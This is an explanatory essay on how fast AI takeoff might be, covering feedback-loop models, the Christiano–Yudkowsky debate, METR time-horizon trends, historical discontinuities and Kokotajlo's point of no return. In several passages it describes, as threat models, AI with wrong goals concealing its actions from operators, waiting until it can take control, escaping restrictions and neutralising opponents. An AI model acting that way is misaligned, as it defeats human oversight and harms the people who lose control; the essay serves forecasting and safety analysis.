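Here η is how strongly better AI technology raises efficiency, and μ is how strongly it shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. λ is lower when researchers working in parallel duplicate more of each other's work. σ is how easily extra output on one research task can make up for a shortage on another.

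From recent data, Tadepalli estimates a return to efficiency of 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and a return to capability of 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22). Efficiency is the tighter constraint, since its central estimate is barely above the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Such acceleration occurs in 49% of simulations overall, but in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of that progress differ by a factor of ten, so better measurements could resolve much of the uncertainty.

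Tadepalli's 49% and the AI Futures Project's 38% refer to different conditions, since the second covers only improvements in research taste. Neither is a forecast of how long takeoff will last. Even if the loop speeds up, it can take years if the first few rounds are slow. It can also reach superintelligence while slowing down, provided it starts quickly enough.

Another limit is the time each round takes. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) starts from an equation common in work on this subject, dA/dt = kA^r, where A measures AI capability. If r is greater than 1, growth is hyperbolic. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before, so a ratio of 0.7 corresponds to an r of about 1.5.

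Ord shows that growth of this kind is possible only if the *generation time*, the duration of one pass around the feedback loop, falls rapidly towards zero. In the table above, the tenth doubling at b = 0.7 takes only five days. If developers need a month to train and test each new AI system, they can't keep up that pace unless every system is several doublings better than its predecessor.

Other curves rise faster than any exponential but never become infinite. One is A = A₀^(e^t), the solution to dA/dt = A ln A, where A₀ is the starting level. Whether a curve becomes infinite does not by itself determine the length of a takeoff, because superintelligence is a finite level and AI could reach it quickly on either kind of curve. Generation time does set a minimum length, because AI must complete every round needed to reach superintelligence.

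### How forecasts of the duration have changed

In December 2025, the model with Lifland's settings produced a 26% chance that going from automated coder to superintelligence would take under a year, and a 43% chance that it would take under three. His own forecasts were 30% and 60%, the AI Futures Project reports. The model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy, which he thought would make long takeoffs less likely. Developers with vast amounts of AI labour might also turn to research that needs less computing power.

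These figures look much like Davidson's 25% and 50%, but Lifland's interval runs all the way to superintelligence.

The AI Futures Project's next update, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), barely changed the expected time between the automated coder and top-expert-dominating AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their median dates for the first milestone about a year and a half earlier, and their dates for the second by a similar amount. Kokotajlo also adjusted some of his takeoff settings to make progress slightly faster.

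In August, the AI Futures Project corrected the model in the direction Ord's argument suggests. A better algorithm doesn't improve AI systems until a developer trains one with it, and the model now simulates that training. This change made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model.

Brendan Halstead, another forecaster in the group, further adjusted the time from automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI. Halstead gave each simulated takeoff a maximum length of two, five or ten years, or no maximum, with equal probability. These limits stand in for AI's help with making chips, and they mean that at most half of takeoffs can last longer than five years and at most a quarter longer than ten. In a quarter of cases, Halstead also set a minimum of six months, in case real research contains sequential steps that the model misses. The group's forecasts now all assume that nobody deliberately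 slows AI down.

The largest change came in November 2026, after METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied the developer Anthropic from the inside. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been under 4% in even the group's most aggressive model.

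The group now thinks a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and its members give a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028. If both milestones fall in 2027, the step between them would take less than a year. Lifland and colleagues also cite a simple model by Davidson in which superintelligence is about a year away if software improvements alone can sustain the acceleration.

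Outsiders can't check much of the evidence on how long AI would take to go from human-level to superhuman. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important data from METR's published report, saying it was proprietary. Cotra, who works at METR, said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but that the debate needs far more and better evidence.

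Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic but disputes what that implies about superintelligence. METR's report concerns the automation of AI research. Going from there to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything may require data from other fields, which might be slow to collect. The AI Futures Model treats this step as one more milestone of AI research, so any sign of faster automation also moves its forecast of superintelligence earlier. Tadepalli considers this bottleneck plausible but not certain, and adds that extra computing power for experiments probably explains some of Anthropic's acceleration.

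If Tadepalli is right, AI could automate AI research in 2027 and still take many years to reach superintelligence. The recent evidence is therefore stronger on how soon the takeoff might start than on how long it will last.

### Measuring takeoff by physical technology

A weaker definition of AGI can also make the same future seem to have a longer takeoff. Cotra argues that people who expect AGI within a year or two often have a milder version of it in mind, which makes the takeoff they expect seem longer than it is. Suppose two people both expect AI to automate programming in 2028 and all other cognitive work in 2031, with superintelligence following in 2032. The one who calls the 2028 system AGI will report a four-year takeoff, while the one who reserves the term for the 2031 system will report a one-year takeoff.

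"Superintelligence" is also hard to define, because it's hard to say how superhuman an AI has to be without naming things it could do. Cotra therefore suggests measuring takeoff by the speed of progress in physical technology. Her baseline is the average pace of the past 20 years in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics, industrial chemistry and spacecraft. She imagines that from 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in these fields, and asks how many years of progress at the old pace each calendar year would bring.

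On the fast view, software improves itself for some months and produces vastly superhuman AI while physical technology hardly changes. That AI then needs only months, weeks or days to create technologies that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, AI's self-improvement can't accelerate until AI and robots have also automated the physical work of making chips and everything else AI depends on. Progress in physical technology would speed up visibly before AI could do all of a scientist's thinking, and the world would still be unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most people who aren't worried about AI expect less change than either view predicts, with automated science speeding up progress modestly or merely keeping it from slowing down.

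The measure makes the stakes of the disagreement easier to see. If each calendar year brings ten years of progress, a country with a six-month lead in AI is five years ahead in technology. If each brings 600 years of progress, the same lead puts it 300 years ahead, which could be enough to dominate every other country militarily.

Cotra's measure is hard to apply because nobody can observe how fast people would have progressed without AI, and a year of progress in batteries isn't obviously equal to a year of progress in spacecraft. It also gives a rate rather than a duration, so calculating how long takeoff lasts still requires choosing how many years of progress mark its end.

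New technology can also spread much more slowly than AI develops it. Davidson tentatively thought that, even if the AI shared human goals, the economy would take around ten years to go from using AI for 20% of its tasks to using it for more than 95%, compared with his estimate of three years for AI to develop the abilities. Businesses are slow to adopt new tools, workers would resist losing their jobs, and people would hesitate to hand over important decisions. If the AI did not share human goals, he expected its effects to arrive faster than its abilities had, because it might hold back until it could take control and then ignore the limits people had set.

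## Whether progress is continuous or jumps

A takeoff can be short without containing a jump. In Davidson's aggressive case, which lasts six months, effective compute grows faster and faster as AI takes over more of the research, but it never jumps. Progress counts as continuous if each advance arrives about when past trends suggested.

### Measuring a jump in years

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by Katja Grace and others at AI Impacts, defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what people would have predicted by extending the earlier trend. It measures a discontinuity's size by how many years earlier the advance arrived than that trend predicted.

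Suppose the best machine of five years ago scored 600 units, and the record had been rising by two units a year. A new machine now scores 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old pace, and only five have passed, so the machine is 95 years early. On any trend with a steady yearly gain,

size of jump = (new level − old level) / yearly gain − years elapsed.

AI Impacts calls a jump moderate if it equals 10 to 100 years of progress at the previous rate, and large if it equals more. It also calls a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point falls well outside any plausible continuation of it.

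The size of a jump depends on which curve people extend. If the score had been growing by a third of a percent a year, which is also two units at 600, it would have taken 86 years to reach 800, and the new machine would be 81 years early. The choice of curve matters far more for the steamship *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Compared with exponential growth in the size of British warships, it was around 400 years early. But the warships' growth had been closer to hyperbolic, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Someone who expects AI progress to be hyperbolic will therefore find fewer jumps than someone who extends an exponential.

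AI Impacts examined 38 technological trends and found ten events that produced large, robust jumps (Grace, 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). About a third of the trends contained at least one such jump, and these jumps accounted for 14% of the progress in an average trend. The group looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these figures are at best an upper limit on how common jumps are in technology generally.

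Jumps were much more common in single features of a product, such as a ship's size, than in other measures. The 16 product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, counting moderate and unclear ones, and the other 22 measures averaged 0.7. One invention can be a jump on one measure and not on another. Explosives took about a thousand years to go from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful, a jump equal to some 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, but AI Impacts found no clear sign that they made explosive power cheaper. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, which was far faster than a ship for a short message, but a ship was still faster for messages over about 1,400 words.

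Several of the jumps happened when a technology crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further for years before 1919, but they had no effect on the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly the whole way. By then planes were so much faster than ships that the first non-stop crossing was about four times as fast as the best liner. Grace worked out that if the Wright brothers' 1903 plane had had the range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Ballistic missiles are a stricter case, because a missile has to travel at thousands of miles an hour to cross the Atlantic at all. Someone could have predicted the jump in crossing times from rocket speeds, but not from earlier crossing times.

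### Continuous progress can be very steep

Barnett applied this idea to AI in *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019). He described a continuous takeoff as one in which powerful AI develops "roughly in line with what we would have expected by extrapolating from past progress" and no project suddenly produces an AI much more competent than everything before it.

He preferred "continuous" to "slow" because continuous progress can be quick. His example was the generative adversarial network, a type of AI that creates images. In 2014 these networks made crude black-and-white pictures of faces, and by late 2018 the faces were nearly photorealistic. Each research team improved slightly on the last team's work and used more computing power, so no single step was large.

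Readers objected that a continuous curve can be almost vertical, and some preferred the words "gradual" or "incremental". They were right about the word, since in mathematics a curve that rises from 1 to 100 in an afternoon is continuous if it passes through every level in between. Barnett's definition is stricter because it requires progress to follow its past trend. An afternoon's climb would fail his test if the curve had been nearly flat for ten years, but a curve that has been steep for some time can pass. People who use the definition still have to decide how much of the past to extend, and someone who extended the technological progress of the 1700s would have badly underestimated the 1800s.

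A continuous takeoff can still leave one country or company far ahead. Barnett noted that rifles improved a little each decade, yet nations that could manufacture them conquered many that couldn't. He also thought AI could improve itself without a jump, because an AI that far surpasses people at designing machines should come shortly after one that surpasses them by slightly less. The newer system would then have only a modest advantage over people working with the older one.

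He cared about the distinction because it affects how to make AI safe. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, developers can watch for systems that pursue the wrong goals, shut them down and use existing AI to monitor new AI. If one system might suddenly surpass everything else, developers have to get its goals right the first time.

### Whether a slightly worse version comes first

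Christiano argued for gradual progress on the grounds that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the full version, so somebody will usually build it first. He also argued that if an extremely intelligent AI would transform the world, a slightly less intelligent one should transform it almost as much. He thought the history of technology strongly supported this pattern, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception.

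Money is an important part of Christiano's argument. In his 2018 essay, quoted at length in Yudkowsky and Christiano, he imagines a developer that can raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Six months earlier, somebody could almost certainly have profited by spending half as much on an AI that merely transformed the world. He makes the same point about self-improvement. If an AI could one day make itself vastly more capable within a day, then an AI that could do so in a month should have existed years earlier and would already have started the takeoff.

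He also thought that if AI's contribution to AI research grows smoothly, it should overtake the human contribution while AI still needs something like a year to double its impact. He saw no reason for it to stay behind until AI could double its impact in ten seconds. But he thought a hard takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research, or were unable to, and then suddenly started.

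Yudkowsky accepted that there would be precursors but argued that an earlier system can contain 95% of the technology and have much less than 10% of the impact. He asked for an example of a cryptocurrency that had nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and carried a tenth as many transactions. He also argued that the program AlphaGo added only a little to existing AI methods but still broke the trend in how well computers played Go.

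Yudkowsky's main physical example was the first nuclear reactor, a pile built in a squash court at the University of Chicago. An hour before it became critical, the pile was almost critical and produced very little power. The difference lies in the neutron multiplication factor k, the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the previous one. After n generations, one neutron has become kⁿ neutrons. If k is 0.999, the original supply has almost vanished after 10,000 generations. If k is 1.001, each neutron has become about 22,000. He expected self-improving AI to have a similar threshold.

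The example shows that a tiny change in a cause can completely change the outcome, but that change can still be slow, because growth just above the threshold takes many generations. At k = 1.001, doubling takes 693 generations. This is quick in a reactor, where a generation lasts a fraction of a second. If developers needed a month to design, train and test each new AI, 693 generations would take 58 years. To double within a year at that pace, each system would have to improve on the last by about 6%. A threshold therefore leads to a sudden takeoff only if the generations are short or the gain from each one is already large when AI crosses it.

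Yudkowsky's reply also describes thresholds that depend on the world around the AI. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators would expect them to catch it, so it would do nothing suspicious, while one that could hide everything might act immediately. Law and bureaucracy could create a similar threshold. He said researchers can already design a vaccine in about a day and the remaining delay comes from getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change little. He expected modest amounts of cleverness to be largely wasted in this way until an AI was clever enough to get around the rules.

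This claim applies much better to some industries than others. Christiano answered that somebody somewhere would be willing to build things such as factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and power lines. He thought it unlikely that every country would forbid them. Regulation also does little to stop an AI developer from using AI in its own research, where both men expected the most important effects.

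They also disagreed about whether investors would find the right approach early enough. Christiano expected AI to attract so much money that any promising approach would already have funding. He thought AlphaGo's jump came from a large laboratory entering a field that individual programmers had led, which can't happen once large laboratories are competing everywhere. Yudkowsky replied that inventors often succeed where few others are looking. He argued that the Wright brothers had a tiny budget compared with the world's spending on transport, and that a world spending a trillion dollars on AI could also overlook a strange prototype at the edge of the field. Christiano conceded part of this point, saying that he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total spending on AI research rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

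### Chimpanzees and humans

The strongest evidence for Yudkowsky's side comes from biology. Human and chimpanzee brains are very similar, but only humans have built reactors and spacecraft. If AI's development resembles human evolution, the last system before human-level AI could contribute as little to the economy as a chimpanzee does.

Christiano answered that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not usefulness, and that a trait not under selection can change abruptly when something else happens to alter it. AI developers deliberately select for usefulness. If general intelligence is very useful, they will accept higher costs or slower systems to get a little of it early.

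Yudkowsky objected that this explains away the only example we have without offering a definite alternative. Evolution adds only a few genes at a time, and our ancestors needed brains for making stone tools and outwitting one another. Yet those same brains could also do physics, chemistry and metallurgy. So a small change to a chimpanzee-like design can produce an enormous range of abilities at once, whatever evolution was selecting for. He saw no reason to assume that AI developers would never come across a similar change.

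*Continuing the takeoffs debate* splits Christiano's answer into two separate claims. The first is that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had favoured cultural ability from the start. The second is that AI developers will keep selecting for whatever makes their systems more capable. The essay concentrates on culture because nearly all intellectual work builds on what others have learned, and because it's easier to picture primitive culture than primitive science.

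The second claim is fairly safe for abilities that customers want. The first is about what would have happened in a different history, and it could be false. If no simple change would have given chimpanzees a little culture, then selecting for culture earlier would not have helped, and the human jump would be evidence about intelligence itself.

Some writers take the comparison with evolution further, arguing that evolution created brains that learn far faster than genes can change, and that AI training might likewise create something inside a model that improves much faster than training changes the model. Quintin Pope rejects this use of the analogy in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*.

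Christiano's answer shows that we can't infer from human evolution how suddenly AI's usefulness will grow, because the selection pressures are so different. Yudkowsky's rejoinder shows that small design changes can produce large gains in generality, but not that developers will find such a change late or that nothing useful will precede it. Yudkowsky called it very plausible that AI would become general at an earlier and weaker stage than our ancestors did. He denied only that the weak system would remain weak for years, since its developers could quickly give it a hundred times as much computing power.

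Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble turning their disagreement into a bet. In 2021 Christiano predicted that OpenAI's coding model, Codex, might quickly reach annual revenue of somewhere below $10 million and then double it every year. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be very surprised by either five years of stagnation or a massive leap within two years. He agreed that if AI clearly caused the world economy to grow 10% in a year, events would look much more like Christiano's forecast.

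### Recent progress on different measures

Yudkowsky also asked what anyone would put on the vertical axis of a graph of AI progress. METR, the organisation that studied Anthropic, has offered one answer. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, then finds a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that AI models master ordinary tests so quickly that no single test covers enough years to show a long trend. Human working time lets METR put one-second and eight-hour tasks on the same scale.

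METR first estimated that time horizons were doubling every seven months, or growing a little over threefold a year. By early 2026 they were growing about tenfold a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*, which predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. That slowdown had not appeared by November, when METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is still about tenfold a year.

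AI Impacts' method can be applied roughly to these figures. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, though on newer and harder tasks. At seven months per doubling, that increase would have taken 33 months, but it took 20, so the models were about 13 months early. At 3.6 months per doubling, it would have taken 17 months, so they were about three months late. Progress since early 2025 has therefore been somewhat faster than the old trend and close to the new one. Neither gap is close to the ten years that AI Impacts requires for even a moderate jump.

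AI Impacts' requirement of ten years' progress in one jump is almost impossible to meet on a trend this steep. Ten years of doubling every 3.6 months multiplies the time horizon by about ten billion, so a model would have to go straight from tasks that take a person 27 hours to tasks that take more than 30 million years. A model one year ahead of the trend would have ten times the expected horizon, which could matter a great deal for a takeoff, but AI Impacts would not have counted it.

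Smaller jumps are hard to distinguish from measurement error. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) gives a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a plausible range of 5 to 66. At the current pace, AI takes over a year to cross that range. Whether a result looks like a jump also depends on the required success rate. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Opus 4.5 set a record of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success, but its horizon at 80% success was 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models.

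Anthropic's model Mythos prompted a similar disagreement in 2026. It completed so many of METR's tasks that one forecaster worried it had "broken" the graph, but the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that it was not far off trend on a broader index of AI capabilities. How progress looks also depends on which models people include. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that public models alone could suggest a single step up at Mythos, with no change in pace before or after, but he sees a continuing acceleration once he adds the models that Anthropic has kept private.

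METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in pace rests partly on Anthropic's version of the broader index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores have grown at about 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes a line that suddenly steepens, which is a change in slope rather than a jump in level. A year at the new rate puts the index only about eleven months ahead of its old trend. But Grace found that changes in slope and jumps often occur together. Of AI Impacts' 38 trends, 15 had a sharp change of pace, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity.

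Both indexes depend mainly on work that computers can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a clear acceleration on several measures around the time developers released the first reasoning models in 2024, but warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. The writer Ramez Naam makes a stronger criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's records of its own research. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's AI could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly than extensions of METR's graph predicted.

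Scores on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 seem to have jumped rather than risen steadily. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all of its unfamiliar environments, and the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

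A rise of 70 points in eight months looks like a jump, but AI Impacts' method can't measure its size because the test was new in March and had no earlier trend to extend. Percentages are also a poor measure of progress. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that test scores can show which of two models is better but not by how much, since a small rise in score may reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse.

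Steady improvement could produce such a rise. Suppose a model scores 1% in March and its odds of success roughly double every month. It would score 4% in May, 13% in July, 38% in September and 70% in November. The score would rise 12 points in the first four months and 57 in the next four, even though the odds grew at the same rate throughout. Nobody has shown that the real scores followed this path. But chess ratings, which are based on the odds of winning, rose from 1984 to 2018 without ever jumping ahead by ten years' worth of progress at the previous rate. Grace found them so smooth that a point just four years ahead of trend stands out.

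Christiano wrote that AI that is mediocre at improving itself would come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that the gap might be a month, or perhaps an hour. Anthropic's progress has been unusually fast for about a year, and METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. If that counts as mediocre self-improvement, the intermediate stage has already lasted much longer than Yudkowsky suggested. Yudkowsky could answer that it doesn't count, because human researchers still direct the work and no AI is redesigning itself alone. Christiano's milestone was AI that doubles the pace of the whole field, and he thought the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three.

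## Scenarios on which the tests disagree

AI's abilities and its effects on the economy can grow at different rates, so a takeoff can be slow by one test and fast by another. Four hypothetical scenarios illustrate the main combinations.

In the *delayed release* scenario, developers build human-level AI in January 2030 and superintelligence nine months later, each about when past trends predicted. Regulators and cautious managers keep these systems out of the economy until the end of 2034. World output grows 3% a year until then and doubles during 2035.

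In *gradual release*, the laboratories have the same history, but businesses start adopting AI in 2030 and take many years to finish. World output doubles in eight years, then in four, two and one, with the one-year doubling in 2044.

In *steady adoption*, AI also stays on trend but improves more slowly, and businesses start using each new system immediately. Human-level AI arrives in January 2038 and superintelligence in January 2044. World output follows exactly the same path as in gradual release.

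In the *costly surprise* scenario, a government takes over most of its country's computing centres and builds human-level AI in January 2030, fifteen years ahead of trend. The system costs too much for most uses, and shortages of computing power delay superintelligence until January 2042. World output follows the gradual-release path with a four-year lag.

| | Economic test | Duration test | Continuity test |
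|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | Fast: 13% growth in the four years before output doubles in one | Fast: nine months | Slow: on trend |
| Gradual release | Slow: passes both clauses | Fast: nine months | Slow: on trend |
| Steady adoption | Slow: passes both clauses | Slow: six years | Slow: on trend |
| Costly surprise | Slow: passes both clauses | Slow: twelve years | Fast: fifteen years ahead of trend |

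Delayed release and gradual release differ only in how businesses adopt AI, but they produce opposite economic results. A delay postpones the growth without making it less abrupt, while gradual adoption smooths it out.

World output is the same every year in the gradual release and steady adoption scenarios, although superintelligence arrives more than thirteen years earlier in gradual release. An economist therefore couldn't tell the two scenarios apart from world output figures, even perfect ones.

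Quick adoption doesn't guarantee that a takeoff counts as slow either. If AI output tripled every year from a small base, as in the two-part economy described earlier, the takeoff would fail the eight-year clause.

### The point of no return

World output may be the wrong thing to watch altogether. Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes*, argues that people trying to reduce the risks from AI should care most about the *point of no return*, the day they lose the ability to reduce those risks significantly. This could happen years before any AI holds political power. He gives three examples:

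- A developer has a superhuman AI that it has not released, and nobody knows how to make such a system share human goals. Competitors will soon build and release their own, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger.
- Many weaker AI systems are already at work in the economy and a slow takeoff is beginning. AI is improving much faster than safety methods, but the systems earn so much money that slowing down has become politically impossible.
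- AI is good at persuasion and not much else. Public debate has become so tribal that no government or AI developer will take the risks seriously.

Kokotajlo adds that people might lose their influence gradually over several years. One critic thought this should have been the main point, since people have always had some influence over the future and have been losing parts of it all along. On that view, any single date for the loss is an approximation. It can still be useful if most of the loss happens within a short period.

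Kokotajlo's case against using world output follows from this idea. Faster growth and the point of no return are both effects of AI's abilities, and both come after a delay. Suppose the abilities needed to speed up growth arrive in year G and take g years to affect output, while the abilities that cost people control arrive in year P and take p years to do it. The point of no return comes first if

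P + p < G + g.

If AI that can speed up growth arrives in 2028 and takes eight years to spread, growth rises in 2036. If AI that can take control arrives in 2031 and needs two years to do so, the point of no return is in 2033, three years before growth rises, even though the AI that can speed up growth arrived first. Anyone who expects growth and the point of no return to coincide has to explain why both abilities would arrive at the same time and take equally long to have their effects.

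Kokotajlo thought the point of no return would probably come first, though he wasn't confident. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace ordinary workers but could still be worth the price to a political faction. Wars can also be quicker than economic change, which may require building new factories and displacing established companies. Hernán Cortés, for example, conquered Mexico in about two years. An AI with the wrong goals might not need to fight anyone. If officials already believed its safety measures worked, it would only have to help them ignore the people who disagreed.

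Growth could also stay ordinary because rival superpowers keep their best AI secret, or because adopting a new technology is expensive. A commenter cited research on steam engines, electric dynamos and computers showing that such technologies can reduce output at first, while businesses pay to reorganise.

Kokotajlo reports that Christiano wasn't persuaded and still expected growth to speed up first. Christiano thought companies could develop AI products much faster than they had developed earlier technologies, leaving them months or years to use each generation of AI before a substantially better one appeared. In terms of the inequality, he expected g to be small.

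### European conquest before 1700

Kokotajlo also offered the European conquests as a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships dominated the oceans. He thought it was already clear by then which societies would dominate the world, and that other peoples could do little to change it. Yet world output didn't grow much faster until the Industrial Revolution, which began around 1760 and had its largest effects on growth from about 1850. Christiano had once compared a slow takeoff to the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed. If that comparison holds, Kokotajlo argued, the equivalent of the European conquests could be over before growth noticeably increased.

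A commenter replied that growth was already unusually high by 1700, especially in Europe. Britain's population grew about 0.4% a year between 1500 and 1700, up from a little over 0.1% in the previous five centuries. Even the slower rate was fast by ancient standards. An economy that grew 0.14% a year from 5000 BC to AD 1000 would have become about 4,000 times larger, but the usual estimates for that period are closer to fifty times.

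The commenter's country figures are for population, which is only a rough guide to output, and the older world estimates are weak. In Kokotajlo's series, world output grew 0.4% a year between 1650 and 1700, slightly slower than in the early 1300s. An observer before 1700 could reasonably have taken the rise for noise or recovery from disasters.

The commenter then gave a modern version of the example, in which US output doubles in 15 years and again in seven, and a cautious observer accepts that growth has changed only at the end of the seven years. The commenter wouldn't find this surprising. Kokotajlo accepted that the example supported his argument less than he had thought. He also agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, since growth should speed up there first, though he thought most of his argument applied to both.

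This narrows the disagreement considerably. Growth may well provide some warning before the point of no return, at least in the leading countries, but people might not recognise it until it is too late.

### Five features of a slow takeoff

Kokotajlo proposed a replacement for the economic test, based on what the world is like in the period before the first major point of no return. A takeoff is slower the more it has these features:

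1. Smaller AI failures happen before catastrophic ones, so people can learn from them.
2. The most important AI systems are varied, rather than copies of one model.
3. Many more people are worried about the risks from AI.
4. Progress is spread across many leading projects.
5. The world has visibly changed, with new technologies and important events arriving quickly.

Kokotajlo described two opposed scenarios to show how much this definition can differ from the economic test. In one, businesses take years to deploy each new AI technology, but an AI with the wrong goals needs much less time to neutralise its opponents. The point of no return therefore comes before economic growth rises. By then weaker systems have earned a great deal of money, there have been several alarming failures, and many different projects are competing. He counts this takeoff as slow. But it is fast by the economic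 test, because AI research speeds up sharply soon afterwards and annual growth jumps from 3% to 300% without stopping at 30%.

In the other scenario, a government and a technology company pool a country's largest computing centres and build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. It is clever enough to neutralise its opposition, and the point of no return soon passes with little warning. But the AI is too expensive to transform the economy, and it needs time to get more computing power and escape the restrictions on it. World output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. The takeoff is therefore slow by the economic test, although people had almost no time to respond.

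Kokotajlo admits that the five features don't classify takeoffs precisely. For example, a takeoff might have several very different AI systems, all from one company, and frequent failures that the public ignores. He gives no rule for weighing the features against each other.

The list also includes some things other than speed, such as the number of leading projects. And if "slow" means that people have had warnings and are paying attention, the claim that slow takeoffs are safer becomes partly true by definition. The list is more useful as five separate questions than as another definition of "slow".

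### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

Davidson distinguishes *capability takeoff*, the growth of AI's abilities around human level, from *impact takeoff*, the growth of AI's effects on the economy or some other part of the world. This distinction doesn't redefine speed. His rough estimates, given earlier, were about three years for capability takeoff and about ten for impact takeoff in the economy.

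Suppose AI becomes able to do 20% of tasks in 2030 and all of them in 2033, and superintelligence arrives in 2034. If businesses use AI for 20% of tasks in 2031 and raise that share evenly to 95% over ten years, AI does a little over 40% of the economy's tasks when superintelligence arrives.

The real pace would probably be uneven. A developer may prefer using its best AI to improve the next one over selling it, and then release a superhuman system once further research is no longer worthwhile. Superhuman AI might also help its owners persuade regulators to let them deploy it. Effects that had lagged for years could then arrive quickly, as in the delayed release scenario. Within AI R&D, Davidson expected effects to follow abilities closely, because developers face fewer rules there and have strong reasons to use their own systems.

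He also gave about a 15% chance that people would get little economic warning, with AI adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy, not counting its work on AI research, before some AI could disempower humanity. That is roughly as much as world output grows in an ordinary year, and it would require automating only about 6% of cognitive tasks. He expected AI to be able to do over 60% of cognitive tasks, and probably over 85%, before it was that dangerous.

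Davidson thought large commercial effects would very likely come first. This is compatible with Kokotajlo's argument, because $3 trillion spread over several years would barely raise the growth rate, and Kokotajlo was asking about a rise to roughly 9% a year.

Alexander gives his own estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He starts from AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs:

| Time from that AI until | 25% chance it is under | 50% chance it is under | 75% chance it is under |
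|---|---|---|---|
| AI is smarter than the top geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | Not given |
| The point of no return | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

He therefore expects superhuman AI to arrive before human-level AI has finished spreading. Personal computers took about 20 years to spread to most jobs, and he chose ten years for AI partly because AI has spread faster so far. In the scenario he finds most likely, economic growth soars in the late 2030s and early 2040s, and the point of no return comes at around the same time, whereas Kokotajlo expects a long gap between them.

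Sarma and colleagues divide the process into three stages: a capability exists somewhere, people put it to work, and society measurably changes. In American manufacturing, productivity gains came two to four decades after the first use of electricity. AI may spread faster because companies can distribute software almost instantly, and capable AI could help people adopt it. Computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will exist, while economists usually forecast when the economy will change. A forecast of AGI by 2030 and a forecast of no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

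### What the tests find in late 2026

World output is not growing unusually fast. Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026) reports that the International Monetary Fund expects growth of 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, after 3.5% in 2025.

World growth would show no acceleration even without the war in the Middle East. According to Global Times' *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026), the fund estimates that closing the Strait of Hormuz lowered growth by a net amount of about 0.3 percentage points, so growth would otherwise have been around 3.4%. The world total obscures a growing divide between countries, since 32 of them account for 95% of global growth, and the strongest have little exposure to the energy shock and a large role in making AI hardware.

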